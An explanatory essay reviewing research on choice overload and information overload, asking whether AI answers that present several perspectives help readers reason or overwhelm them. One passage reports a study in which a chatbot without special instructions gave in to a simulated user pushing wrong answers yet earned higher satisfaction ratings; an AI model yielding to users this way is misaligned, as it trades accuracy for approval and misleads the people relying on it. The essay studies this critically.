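# Does presenting many perspectives help people reason or overwhelm them?

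## Perspectives, options and what counts as helping someone reason

When someone asks an AI system a contested or difficult question, the system can give one answer, or it can present several with the reasons people have for each. Presenting several might inform readers better and let them judge for themselves. It might also tire them, or give them the impression that nobody knows the answer.

Evidence on this question comes from several fields. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied what happens when shoppers face more products. Interest in this grew after an experiment in which a large display of jams sold less than a small one. Medical researchers have tested booklets and websites that lay out every treatment for a condition. Researchers have also long run laboratory studies in which people must argue against their own first answer, and in newer studies people read the answers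 of several AI systems at once. The question also matters to AI developers because pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI that reflects the range of reasonable human views, often means showing a user more than one of them.

### Perspectives, arguments, options and advice

A perspective is a position on a question together with the reasons or values behind it. Researchers in language technology use the word more loosely. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews 227 papers and identifies 15 concepts studied under that heading, from moral values and political ideology to single claims. One of its examples is a short text against a gun ban. Besides that position, the text contains a premise (criminals will get guns anyway), a conclusion (a ban will cost innocent lives) and an appeal to security. An answer that reported only "some people oppose a ban"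 would keep the position but omit the reasons and values a reader could weigh.

An argument is a set of premises that support a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) separates theoretical arguments, which bear on whether a claim is true, from practical ones, which bear on what to do. A perspective is broader than an argument and can rest on several arguments of both kinds.

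Perspectives are harder to count than sentences. In *Seeing Things from a Different Angle*, Chen and colleagues (2019) treat two perspectives as equivalent when they make the same point about a claim, and they want a system to find a small set without duplicates. By that standard, three paragraphs that each praise car-free streets for being quiet count as one perspective.

An option is one of several mutually exclusive things a person can choose. A shopper who takes one jam home, for example, leaves the others on the shelf. Readers don't have to choose among perspectives this way. They can accept a reason from one and a caution from another, or see merit in several without adopting any.

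Advice includes more than recommendations. In *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) distinguished recommending an option, warning against one, giving information about the options, and suggesting how to decide. An AI answer that only sets out several perspectives gives advice in the form of information. If it also suggests a way to weigh them, it advises on how to decide as well.

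For a patient with a damaged knee, surgery and physiotherapy are options. "Start with exercises, because an operation carries risks and can wait" is a perspective, and the part after "because" is its argument. When a doctor says it to the patient, it is also advice.

### Three questions

What counts as a good result depends on the question. Three examples cover most of the ground.

Whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical masks is a factual question, and the answer is that they usually do. *Effectiveness of Cloth Masks for Protection Against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* draws on a review of 19 studies in which cloth masks generally filtered less well than medical ones, with wide variation between materials. *Face Masks in the New COVID-19 Normal* cites tests in which 97 per cent of particles passed through the cloth masks and 44 per cent through the medical masks. However,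 *The impact and effectiveness of the general public wearing masks* includes figures in which one layer of cotton quilt stopped 96 per cent of very small particles, while a surgical mask stopped 76 per cent. A good outcome here is a correct belief held with the right amount of confidence, so a reader should conclude neither that every cloth mask is worse nor that the matter is open. Whether governments should require masks is a separate question, and an answer that mixes the two can make the filtration evidence look more disputed than it is.

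Someone with a torn meniscus, one of the pads of cartilage in the knee, may have to choose between surgery and physiotherapy. In *Knee Arthroscopic Surgery in Middle-Aged Patients With Meniscal Symptoms*, Sonesson, Springer and colleagues (2024) describe the short- and medium-term evidence as showing little or no effect in favour of surgery. *Toward designing human intervention studies to prevent osteoarthritis after knee injury* summarises the STARR trial, which studied 100 younger patients, aged 18 to 45, with a recent injury. After two years, early surgery was not superior to physiotherapy with the option of surgery later. These results narrow the decision, but it remains personal because patients differ in how they feel about an operation, months of exercises or an uncertain recovery.

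A good outcome is a choice that fits the person's informed values. In interviews for *‘Obviously, because it’s a tear it won’t necessarily mend itself’*, many patients regarded surgery as a definitive fix and could not see how physiotherapy would help a torn structure. Someone who picks surgery for that reason might change their preference after learning what the trials found, so their choice may not fit their informed values.

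The disagreement over whether a city should close its centre to cars is partly about facts and largely about values. The planning committee in Ystad, a Swedish town, rejected a citizens' proposal for a total ban because residents, visitors and delivery vehicles need access, according to Kungjort's *Inget bilförbud i centrala Ystad* (2026). The cycling campaign Spokes makes the opposite case in *City of Edinburgh Council, meeting 29 October 2026* (2026), citing danger, noise and pollution, and recalling the crowded café tables on one street during a car-free day in Edinburgh in 2002. In Lyon, the dispute is also about who decides. The mayor wants a referendum after the metropolitan authority loosened traffic limits in the centre, as Lyon Mag's *Presqu’île de Lyon* (2026) reports.

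People on the same side can want different things. The Brussels Times' *Seven in ten Brussels residents want more car-free days* (2026) describes a survey, commissioned by a non-profit, in which the 70 per cent in favour of more car-free days split almost evenly between wanting at least two a year, at least four and at least twelve. Measurement can't settle how much a quiet street is worth compared with van access to the door, so two readers can reason well and still disagree. A good outcome for this question is that readers understand why people disagree, including which parts of the dispute more evidence could resolve.

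### What studies measure

Researchers cannot observe "better reasoning" directly. They record one or more of the following.

| Outcome | What researchers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often a person's judgments are right | The reader says cloth masks usually filter less well |
| Calibration | How closely confidence matches accuracy | The reader is fairly sure, and leaves room for exceptions |
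| Knowledge | Correct answers to questions about the facts or the positions | The reader can state the main reasons for and against a car ban |
| Fit with values | Whether the choice matches what the informed person cares about | A patient who most wants to avoid an operation starts with exercises |
| Deferral | Whether the person puts off the choice or makes none | The patient books neither treatment |
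| Regret | Whether the person later wishes they had chosen differently | The patient wishes they had tried exercises first |
| Effort | Time spent, or how demanding the task felt | The reader needs ten minutes instead of two |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the answer, the choice or the process | The reader gives the answer four out of five |

Calibration is the least familiar of these. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains that a well-calibrated person who reports 70 per cent confidence across a set of judgments is right about 70 per cent of the time. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Some experiments measure several outcomes. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), on advice from multiple AI systems, covers accuracy, reliance, changes in confidence, perceived conformity pressure and mental load.

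Measuring several outcomes is useful because they can move in opposite directions. If a study measures only confidence, AI advice can appear to help even when accuracy does not improve. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. After the explanation, they were more confident, but their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 per cent. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) reports that advice raised people's confidence under every rhetorical style tested, including styles that did not improve accuracy.

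Satisfaction can also be a misleading measure of how well a chatbot helps people reason. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a chatbot told to put accuracy ahead of agreement with a version given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, against 59.6 per cent for the other. People who discussed policy questions with the two versions rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first one at 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the other. Because the two results come from different tasks, the study does not show people choosing wrong answers over correct ones, and the chatbot's tone may explain part of the gap in satisfaction.

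Participants also lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6 per cent with the other, though the evidence for an overall difference weakened once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests. It is hard to say whether losing confidence was a harm. It was an improvement if those people had been too sure of themselves, but a question like the four-day week has no established correct answer to check their opinions against.

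Better calibration can also have a downside. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), prompting people to think harder about their own confidence made that confidence more appropriate, but they had a worse experience.

The clearest mixed result comes from job hunting. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, followed students at 11 colleges and universities through their final year. They first measured how strongly each student tended to hold out for the best option instead of accepting one that was good enough. The half with the stronger tendency took jobs that paid more ($44,515 on average, against $37,085 for the other half), but they were less satisfied with those jobs (7.02 against 7.58 on a nine-point scale) and reported more negative feelings at every stage of the search, on a list of emotions that included "overwhelmed". The study is correlational, since nobody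 assigned students to search harder, and salary is only one thing a graduate might want from a job. Still, on the measures available, the students who held out for the best option were both helped and overwhelmed, and the same could be true of someone reading an AI system's account of six perspectives.

### How many perspectives can fail a reader

When people call an answer overwhelming, they usually mean that it causes paralysis. For example, a patient reads seven views on knee surgery, cannot rank them, and does nothing. Researchers measure this as deferral, but waiting is sometimes a sound decision. A patient who reads about the STARR trial and chooses three months of exercises, with surgery in reserve, has made a choice that the evidence supports. A study that recorded only whether patients booked an operation would not distinguish this patient from the one who gave up.

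Shallow processing means judging by surface cues, such as the number of arguments, instead of weighing their content. A reader with ten arguments about car-free streets and two minutes to spare may just count how many fall on each side. This reader decides promptly and may be content with the decision, so measures of deferral or satisfaction won't detect the problem. A researcher can test for it by adding weak arguments to one side and checking whether readers shift towards that side.

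Presenting many perspectives can also mislead readers. Suppose an answer on masks gives one paragraph to the view that cloth filters less well and an equal one to the view that it filters just as well. Both views have some evidence, but the first describes most cloth masks and the second only a few. This is false balance, which means presenting views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion favours one of them. An answer can also mislead by leaving views out. If an answer on car-free centres quotes cyclists and shopkeepers but omits residents who depend on deliveries, it presents several perspectives and still misstates the disagreement. Reading more carefully does little to correct either fault, because both come from which views the system selected and how much space it gave each.

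### Reading the numbers

Much of the evidence pools results from many experiments and reports them as effect sizes with confidence intervals. Suppose readers who see several perspectives average 64 points on a reasoning test and readers who see one average 60, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) of 20. The effect size is the difference relative to that spread, 4 divided by 20, or 0.2. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.5, the extra perspectives could have had no effect or done some harm.

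A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies, usually as a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. This average can be zero even when every study finds that the number of perspectives makes a difference. Suppose 25 studies find an effect of +0.4 and another 25 find −0.4, each with a standard error (its margin of chance error) of 0.1. The average is zero, with a narrow confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.11, and a hurried reader might wrongly conclude that the number of perspectives has no effect.

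Variation between studies beyond what chance would produce is called heterogeneity. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for medical reviewers, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn that the confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, not how far the effects differ. A common measure of heterogeneity is I², the percentage of the variability in results that reflects real differences rather than sampling error. In the invented example it is about 94 per cent, and Deeks and colleagues' rough guide labels anything from 75 per cent upwards "considerable". They also recommend a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study might fall. In the example, it would run from roughly −0.8 to 0.8.

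A moderator is a condition that strengthens, weakens or reverses an effect. If the 25 favourable studies had grouped the perspectives under clear headings and the 25 unfavourable ones had listed them in no order, layout might be a moderator. But the two sets of studies might also differ in other ways, and a researcher who looks for an explanation after seeing the results can nearly always find one.

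## Choice overload: what the meta-analyses found

Most of the interest in choice overload goes back to experiments that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. In the most famous one, they set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store, with either six or 24 exotic jams on display. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon worth a dollar off any jam of that brand. The larger display drew more people but sold far less jam. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that 30 per cent of the people who saw six jams bought one with the coupon, against 3 per cent of those who saw 24.

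In another experiment, people chose a chocolate from either six or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating, and they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 6.3 in the other group). At the end, participants could take their payment as money or a box of chocolates. The box was chosen by 48 per cent of those who had seen six chocolates and 12 per cent of those who had seen 30. Iyengar and Lepper also found that people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

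These results were surprising because most models of choice in economics and psychology assume that an extra option can't make anyone worse off. A shopper who doesn't want the 24th jam can ignore it. If large sets reliably discourage people from choosing, shops could sell more by stocking fewer options, and governments might have reason to limit the number of plans or providers citizens can choose from.

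### Why more options might hurt

The simplest explanation for choice overload is that more options take more work to compare. If a shopper compared every jam with every other, n jams would require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, because each jam pairs with n − 1 others and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice. The small table's 6 jams make 15 pairs and the large table's 24 make 276, so four times as many jams would require about 18 times as many comparisons.

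Few shoppers compare every possible pair of jams, which would take 276 comparisons at the large table. Someone who remembers the best jam so far and tests each new one against it makes one fewer comparison than there are jams, so five at the small table and 23 at the large one. Someone who takes the first jam that seems good enough may stop after two or three. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that people's use of shortcuts may be one reason why overload often fails to appear.

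Choosing is also harder when people don't already know what they want. A shopper who wants apricot jam can ignore the other jars, however many there are, but a shopper with no favourite has to work out what she likes while she compares them. Researchers who wanted to observe overload therefore usually picked unfamiliar products, as Iyengar and Lepper did with their exotic jams.

Larger sets can also increase regret. As a set grows, its best options tend to become more alike and the runner-up more attractive, so it's easier to imagine having been happier with something else and harder to justify picking one over the other. People who expect this regret may prefer not to choose at all. A large set can also raise expectations, so a good chocolate may disappoint someone who expected one of the 30 to be extraordinary.

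These mechanisms are all plausible, but equally plausible ones favour large sets. A bigger selection is more likely to contain something that suits a given person, and it shows people what is available, which can make them more confident in their choice. Evidence from real shops is mixed. Some retailers sold more after cutting the number of products, but in many cases sales fell or stayed the same.

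### An average close to zero

Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as the 249 in the original, and found essentially no difference between six jams and 24. Greifeneder found no difference with exotic chocolates, and an attempt to repeat the effect with jelly beans also failed. These experiments differed slightly from the originals in procedure and culture, but if such small differences can remove the effect, it is not very robust.

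With Todd, they then collected every experiment they could find in which researchers had randomly varied the number of options. They searched journals and conference proceedings, wrote to colleagues and posted calls for unpublished work. They found 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, from 13 journal articles and 16 unpublished manuscripts. Some experiments had several conditions, such as one for experts and one for novices, and they entered these separately where they could, which gave 63 data points. The small sets had seven options on average and the large ones 34. Participants chose among things such as wines, pens, holidays, music, charities and dating partners.

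Scheibehenne and colleagues calculated an effect size for each data point, positive if the larger set did harm and negative if it helped. The original jam study had an effect size of 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88. The average over all 63 data points was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

However, the individual results differed a great deal, and chance alone was unlikely to explain the differences (I² was 68 per cent). The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.35, which implies a prediction interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.7. In a new experiment, a larger set of options could plausibly do substantial harm, do substantial good or have little effect.

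Much of this variation came from a few studies with extreme results. When Scheibehenne and colleagues excluded the six highest and six lowest effects, the average barely changed (0.001) and I² fell to 22 per cent. This suggests that the number of options made little difference in most experiments and had large effects, in one direction or the other, in a minority.

They also tested which features of the studies predicted the results. People with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options, by about half a standard deviation relative to other people. Larger sets also looked better when researchers measured how much people consumed, but that result came from a single set of experiments. The results did not detectably depend on whether the choice was real or hypothetical, whether the study took place in the United States, or whether researchers measured satisfaction or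 the decision to choose.

Even the size of the large set, which ranged from 10 to 300 options, didn't predict the effect. Neither a straight line nor a simple curve fitted the results. If the number of options alone overwhelmed people, one would expect the most overload in the experiments with the most options.

### Four conditions that favour overload

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations from the same literature, covering 7,202 participants, to find out when large sets do harm. It grouped the conditions that researchers had varied into four categories, each of which reliably changed the effect of the number of options. After accounting for these moderators, it found a significant overall effect of larger sets, contrary to the 2010 result.

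The complexity of the choice set depends on how the options relate to each other. Choosing is easy if one option is best in every respect, and hard if each is better in some respects and worse in others. The number of attributes also matters. In experiments by Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber, people chose from six or 30 pencils. The larger set did harm when each pencil was described by six attributes, but not when it was described by one. This makes sense if the burden is the total amount of information, because 30 pencils with one attribute each involve 30 facts, fewer than the 36 for six pencils with six attributes each.

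Task difficulty refers to the circumstances in which people choose. Time pressure is the usual example. Inbar and colleagues found that a larger choice of chocolates lowered satisfaction only when people felt rushed.

Preference uncertainty is how unsure people are about what they want. In Chernev's own 2003 experiments, more options helped people who had an ideal chocolate in mind and harmed those who did not. Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar found that offering 50 coffees instead of five reduced satisfaction among people relatively unfamiliar with coffee and made little difference to the others.

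The remaining condition is the goal of the decision. *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) explains it as the difference between buying and browsing. People who are only browsing can enjoy a large display without pressure to choose from it. Chernev and colleagues also found more overload among people who mainly wanted to keep effort low.

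The table gives the effects that Scheibehenne and colleagues calculated for several such experiments. Positive numbers mean the larger set did harm. The last row concerns the buyer's goal. Gao and Simonson asked some people to pick a bag of jelly beans before deciding whether to buy it, and others to decide whether to buy before picking one.

| Choice | Condition with more overload | Effect | Condition with less overload | Effect |
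|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | No ideal in mind | 0.72 | Ideal in mind | −0.36 |
| 5 or 50 coffees | Unfamiliar with coffee | 0.64 | Familiar with coffee | 0.09 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | Six attributes each | 0.81 | One attribute each | −0.12 |
| 6 or 30 MP3 players | Nine attributes each | 0.54 | Four attributes each | −0.28 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | Time pressure | 1.21 | No time pressure | 0.08 |
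| 10 or 50 jelly beans | Pick first, then decide whether to buy | 0.22 | Decide whether to buy, then pick | −0.67 |

No condition in these experiments had more than 80 participants, and the two time-pressure conditions had only 21 each. With so few people, the true effect of time pressure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to about 2.1, so the direction of the differences is more informative than their size.

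The evidence on goals also has a weakness that the evidence on the other three conditions doesn't have. Zhang and Xu point out that nearly all of these studies asked people to choose between a small selection and a large one, instead of giving them one or the other and observing what happened. Such studies show which selection people prefer, but not how satisfied they would have been after choosing from it, and the jam study showed that a display can attract people without getting them to buy. For the same reason, Chernev and colleagues left these studies out when they estimated the average effect.

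### Why the two analyses disagree

The table also shows most of the difference between the two meta-analyses. Chernev's three experiments of 2003, for example, produced effects of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.47 for people with no ideal option in mind, and −0.36, −0.33 and −0.28 for people who had one. The plain average of these six numbers is only 0.13, although the number of options mattered in all six groups.

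The average also depends on how many people of each kind researchers recruited. If Chernev had run twice as many groups of people with an ideal in mind, the average would have dropped to about −0.02, even though each kind of person responded as before. The average would describe shoppers in general only if the experiments had the same mix of people and circumstances as real life.

"The overall effect" also means something different once an analysis includes moderators. It becomes the expected effect for a type of study that the analyst has to specify. In the 2010 analysis, the plain average was 0.02. The same data gave an estimate of 0.11 for an American working paper from 2004 in which people without clear preferences made a real choice from a large set of 30. Neither figure was significant. Accounting for moderators can also make an estimate more precise, because it leaves less of the variation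 between studies unexplained. A significant effect in 2015 and a null average in 2010 are therefore compatible.

The two teams also counted different outcomes. The 2010 analysis included experiments that measured how much people ate, and in some of these people ate many more jelly beans when an organised display had more varieties. Scheibehenne and colleagues coded this as a benefit of choice, which is debatable, since eating more sweets is not obviously better. According to Zhang and Xu, the 2015 dataset covered satisfaction or confidence, regret, deferral, switching to another option, choice between assortments, and which option people selected, but not quantity eaten. The 2010 team also had to enter a zero for seven results because the original researchers had reported only "no significant difference". This would have hidden any small positive or negative effect in those results.

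The two groups had already debated much of this in print. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman published a comment in the same journal issue as the 2010 analysis. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011), in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, summarise the comment as objecting that an overall average combines studies too different to compare, that the analysis didn't search adequately for conditions sufficient to produce overload, and that the lack of a general negative effect doesn't contradict the choice overload hypothesis.

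They answered the first objection with data. They had originally left out people with prior preferences and people under time pressure, and added them only because the journal's reviewers, one of whom co-wrote the comment, asked them to. Without those groups, the average effect was 0.04, and it was 0.07 after they removed five more data points that critics might find unsuitable. When they left out their own experiments and everyone with prior preferences, expertise or time pressure, 37 data points remained and the average was 0.14, with a confidence interval that still included zero. Stricter selection seems to move the estimate slightly towards overload.

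Their best argument concerns people without clear preferences. Chernev and his co-authors had written that overload reliably occurs in this group. But participants had no strong preferences or expertise in 58 of the 63 data points, and the average effect across all 63 was still about zero. A lack of clear preferences may be necessary for overload, but it is clearly not enough to cause it. Evidence that more options help people who know what they want also doesn't show that more options harm everyone else.

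The last objection concerns the definition of choice overload. The 2010 results count heavily against the claim that more options generally make things worse, but an average effect of zero is compatible with more options making things worse under certain conditions. Scheibehenne and colleagues accepted that researchers might narrow the hypothesis in this way but asked them to state the conditions explicitly, since otherwise any failed experiment could be explained away afterwards. Their request seems right. The four moderators from 2015 are useful to the extent that someone can check for them before seeing the result, which is easy with a time limit and harder with "complexity".

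### Which experiments reach print

Journals are more likely to accept surprising results than dull ones, which could make overload look more common than it is. Scheibehenne and colleagues found signs of this bias. Effect sizes in journal articles were 0.27 higher, in the direction of overload, than those in unpublished work. They also fell by about 0.05 with each year of publication, which would add up to 0.45 between 2000 and 2009. Such a decline is common when a striking early finding is easily published and duller follow-ups come later.

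A meta-analysis that relies mainly on journal articles will therefore tend to find more overload. Selective publication may also distort the evidence on moderators. Many researchers in this field set out to show that an effect reverses, for example that more options harm novices and help experts. If journals prefer clean reversals, they will publish exaggerated effects in both directions. These could cancel out, leaving the average near zero but making moderators look more powerful than they are. Checking whether the average is inflated would not reveal this.

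Later reanalyses did not settle the matter. Zhang and Xu group Simonsohn and colleagues (2014) with the 2010 analysis as finding a general lack of support for choice overload. They group McShane and Böckenholt (2018) with the 2015 analysis by Chernev and colleagues as finding strong evidence for the effect and its moderators. Because the 2015 and 2018 analyses used the same 99 effects, their agreement can confirm that the result survives a change of method, but not that it would appear in new experiments.

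### A best number that moves

Zhang and Xu proposed another explanation for the disagreement. They argue that nearly everyone prefers a few options to only one, so if overload exists, satisfaction must first rise with the number of options and then fall, like an upside-down U. But almost every experiment compares just two set sizes, which is too few to show both the rise and the fall.

If satisfaction peaked at 10 options for newcomers and 20 for experts, and the two curves otherwise had the same symmetrical shape, a study comparing six options with 24 would find newcomers more satisfied with six, which is closer to their peak, and experts more satisfied with 24. A study comparing two options with eight would find both groups more satisfied with eight. Results should therefore disagree most when the two set sizes fall on either side of the peaks, and less when both are very small or very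 large.

Other explanations predict different patterns. If satisfaction rose in a straight line for some people and fell in a straight line for others, disagreement would be the same at every set size. If everyone had the same peak and only the steepness of the curve varied, disagreement would be smallest around that peak. Zhang and Xu proved that a wide class of steadily rising or falling curves cannot make disagreement greatest at middle set sizes. In simulations, their method gave no false positives in 16,000 runs with such curves, and its false-positive rate averaged under 1 per cent when only the steepness varied.

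In the real data, the effects did vary most at middling set sizes. Zhang and Xu sorted the experiments by the average of their two set sizes and calculated the standard deviation of the effects. It was 0.25 for an average of five options, 0.96 for averages of 10 and 11, 1.74 for 12, and around 0.5 from 14 upwards. They conclude that choice overload exists and that the best number of options depends on the person and the situation.

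This would explain why so many sensible analyses failed to find a simple relationship between the number of options and the outcome. However, the argument assumes that researchers chose set sizes independently of the conditions they were testing. Chernev's first two chocolate experiments of 2003, which compared people with and without an ideal in mind, used sets of four and 16, with an average of 10. If researchers looking for reversals tended to use medium-sized sets, effects would vary most in the middle even without an upside-down U. Zhang and Xu found that the pattern survived when they left out one study at a time, which rules out a single study as the cause but not several together. The method also can't show how far a given condition moves the peak.

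Experiments that test many set sizes at once would be more convincing. Zhang and Xu discuss one by Moser and colleagues (2017), in which 611 people chose from 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates on a shopping website. Satisfaction was highest between 24 and 50 options, and standard statistical tests showed no significant overload. If there was a peak, it was well above the six options that did well in the jam study.

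### More charities, more giving

In *Let Me Think About It*, a large experiment from the University of Cambridge, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) tested for choice overload and found something closer to the opposite. They gave British participants £2.50 in tokens, half in each of two rounds, to keep or donate to real charities. Each participant picked a type of cause, such as animal welfare or health, and then saw a list of either five or 40 charities. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that a longer list would reduce donations. Of the 2,398 people assigned to the main conditions, 150 left before seeing any list, mostly because they wanted to keep the money, and the analysis covers the remaining 2,248.

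Among people who could give to only one charity, those with five to choose from gave 62.9 tokens out of 100 on average, and those with 40 gave 66.3. The difference was small, about four pence or 0.1 standard deviations, and in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted. Letting people split their money between several charities had a larger effect, raising donations by about 23 pence. Preselecting a charity, which should have made the decision easier, had no detectable effect on the amount.

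People who saw more charities were also more satisfied, but they found the choice more difficult, thought about it more and tended to report more regret. Chernev and colleagues had concluded that researchers can use satisfaction, regret, deferral and switching interchangeably as measures of overload. In this experiment, a researcher using only one measure would have reported a benefit with satisfaction but overload with regret.

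The result could also support the four moderators. Participants had already chosen a cause they cared about, so every charity on the list was relevant to them. Yeganloo and colleagues designed the experiment this way partly to reduce uncertainty about preferences. They also recruited people who had given at least £50 to charity in the past year. These donors may be better prepared for a list of 40 charities than the average person, although the charities were local and few participants would have recognised them. A larger donation is also not necessarily a better decision, and the experiment doesn't show whether people with 40 options found charities that fitted their values better.

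Other research on giving is as mixed as the research on shopping. Hilmy and colleagues (2023), whose study Yeganloo and colleagues regard as the closest to their own, tested an Indonesian donation platform that showed photographs and detailed stories of individual recipients. Donations were highest with three recipients, lower with eight and lower still with 10. Lindkvist and Luke (2022) compared 16 set sizes and found no significant effect on whether people gave. Ten stories could well burden donors more than 40 names, because a person's story takes longer to read than a name on a list and may be painful to pass over.

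### When overload is likely

The number of options alone is a poor guide to whether people will be overwhelmed. Six options can be too many for someone in a hurry, and 40 can be fine for someone who knows roughly what they are looking for. The best-supported finding is that people with clear preferences cope better with large sets. Both the 2010 and the 2015 analyses found this, even though the two teams disagreed about nearly everything else. Anyone predicting whether a long list will be a burden should probably first ask how familiar the chooser is with the options.

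For people without clear preferences, overload is possible but far from certain. It becomes more likely when each option comes with a lot of information, no option is clearly best, or time is short. There is also some evidence that it is more likely when people expect to have to justify their choice. The experiments on these conditions are few and mostly small, and hardly any combine several conditions, so nobody knows how much worse overload gets when several apply at once.

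Personality seems to matter less than one might expect. Some experiments in the 2010 analysis tested whether large sets are worse for people who hold out for the best option, like some of the students in the job-hunting study. These experiments found no reliable difference.

Having to choose only one option may matter more. In the Cambridge experiment, a longer list made people more inclined to avoid the decision when they had to pick one charity, but not when they could support several. The jam study may therefore not apply to an AI system's answer, since readers don't have to pick just one perspective.

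## Whether viewpoints burden a reader the way products do

The worry that AI systems will overwhelm people with viewpoints borrows much of its force from the research on shopping. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More items can worsen judgment.
2. Readers handle perspectives the way shoppers handle items.
3. An answer with several perspectives contains more items than an answer with one.
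4. So an answer with several perspectives can worsen judgment.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it shows only that more items can make things worse, not that they usually do. In the experiments on choice overload, larger sets did harm under some conditions and good under others, with an average effect near zero. The experiments are also weak evidence about judgment, because most of them measured whether people bought something, how satisfied they were or how much they regretted it, not whether they came to believe something false.

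An answer with several perspectives doesn't necessarily give the reader more to process. A 600-word answer can devote all its words to one view or 100 to each of six. In the pencil experiments, the burden seemed to come from the total number of facts, which could be about equal in the two answers. The reader may also already know some of the perspectives, or some may repeat one another. But several perspectives nearly always introduce disagreement. Jams don't contradict each other, so the jam study can't show how people cope with items that do.

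Most of the argument therefore depends on whether readers really handle perspectives as shoppers handle products.

### How far the comparison holds

Readers, unlike the jam shoppers, can take something from several perspectives. Someone reading about car-free centres might end up supporting a ban that lets vans in before ten in the morning. This freedom can also create work. If the reasons are independent, a reader has to make six judgments to assess six perspectives. If accepting one changes the weight of another, a thorough reader would have to consider 64 combinations of accepted and rejected perspectives, far more than the 15 pairs of jams on the small table, though few readers would be that thorough.

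Perspectives also come with reasons, and a reason can settle the question. A 24th jam doesn't help anyone choose among the other 23, but a seventh view on knee surgery might help a reader choose among the other six if it is the one that includes the result of the STARR trial. The longer answer would then be easier to act on.

Readers can usually avoid picking one perspective, but that freedom matters less when they have to act on what they have read. A patient who agrees with parts of seven views on knee surgery must still decide whether to have the operation.

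Other parts of the comparison are stronger. People have limited attention whether they are looking at jars or reading paragraphs. Someone considering a car ban has to weigh noise, access, safety and trade against each other, much as buyers of MP3 players had to compare nine attributes. And many readers don't know how much they value a quiet street until they start reading about one, much like people who chose from 16 chocolates with no ideal in mind.

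### Which of the three questions is most at risk

The four conditions that favour choice overload apply unevenly to the mask, knee and car ban cases. The entries below are judgments about a typical reader, and individual readers could differ on any of them.

| Condition | Cloth masks | Torn meniscus | Car-free centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Low: one measure, and surgical masks usually do better on it | High: risk, effort and recovery time all count, and neither treatment is best on all of them | High: many values, and no policy serves all of them |
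| Task difficulty | Low | Often high: pain, an appointment to keep, a choice to explain to family | Low, unless a vote is near |
| Preference uncertainty | Hardly relevant, since the question is factual | High for a first injury | Mixed: many residents have firm views |
| Goal | Learn a fact | Choose a treatment | Understand a dispute or form an opinion |

The knee patient is clearly the most at risk of being overwhelmed, because the decision is unfamiliar, the treatments differ in several ways at once, and the patient has to choose. Being able to start with exercises and have surgery later reduces the risk, since the treatments exclude each other less than two jams do. Having only two or three treatments also helps, as the large sets in the 2010 meta-analysis had at least ten options. If the answer still overwhelms this patient, the amount of information about each treatment is a more likely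 cause than the number of treatments.

### Too much information

Information overload occurs when people receive more information than they can process in the time they have, whether or not they have to make a choice. A reader who only wants to understand a dispute over traffic policy in Lyon has nothing to choose, so they can't suffer choice overload, but 4,000 words on the subject could still be too much.

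Reviews of information overload usually propose an upside-down U here too, with decision quality peaking at the limit of what people can process. The idea goes back to Harold Schroder and colleagues in 1967. The two ends of the curve are hard to dispute, since people decide badly when they know nothing and nobody can absorb an unlimited amount. The peak is harder to locate. Unless researchers measure a person's limit beforehand, they can fit almost any result to the curve by saying that people who improved were below their limit and people who got worse had passed it.

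The curve's peak and steepness may also vary from person to person. Walton College's *How Information Volume and Member Characteristics Affect Group Decision Making* describes a study in which researchers expected people confident in their computer skills to make better decisions at both low and high volumes of information, which would flatten the curve, and people anxious about computers to make worse decisions at both ends. If such differences are large, a single recommended length for AI answers would be hard to justify.

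Product reviews resemble perspectives more closely than products do, because a review usually contains a verdict and the reasons for it. *Do People Really Experience Information Overload While Reading Online Reviews?* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2015) reports two online studies with 1,783 participants, who saw products with between zero and 3,000 reviews that were mostly positive, mostly negative or divided. Kwon and colleagues found no clear evidence that overload grew with the number of reviews, since participants relied on only a handful when deciding what to buy.

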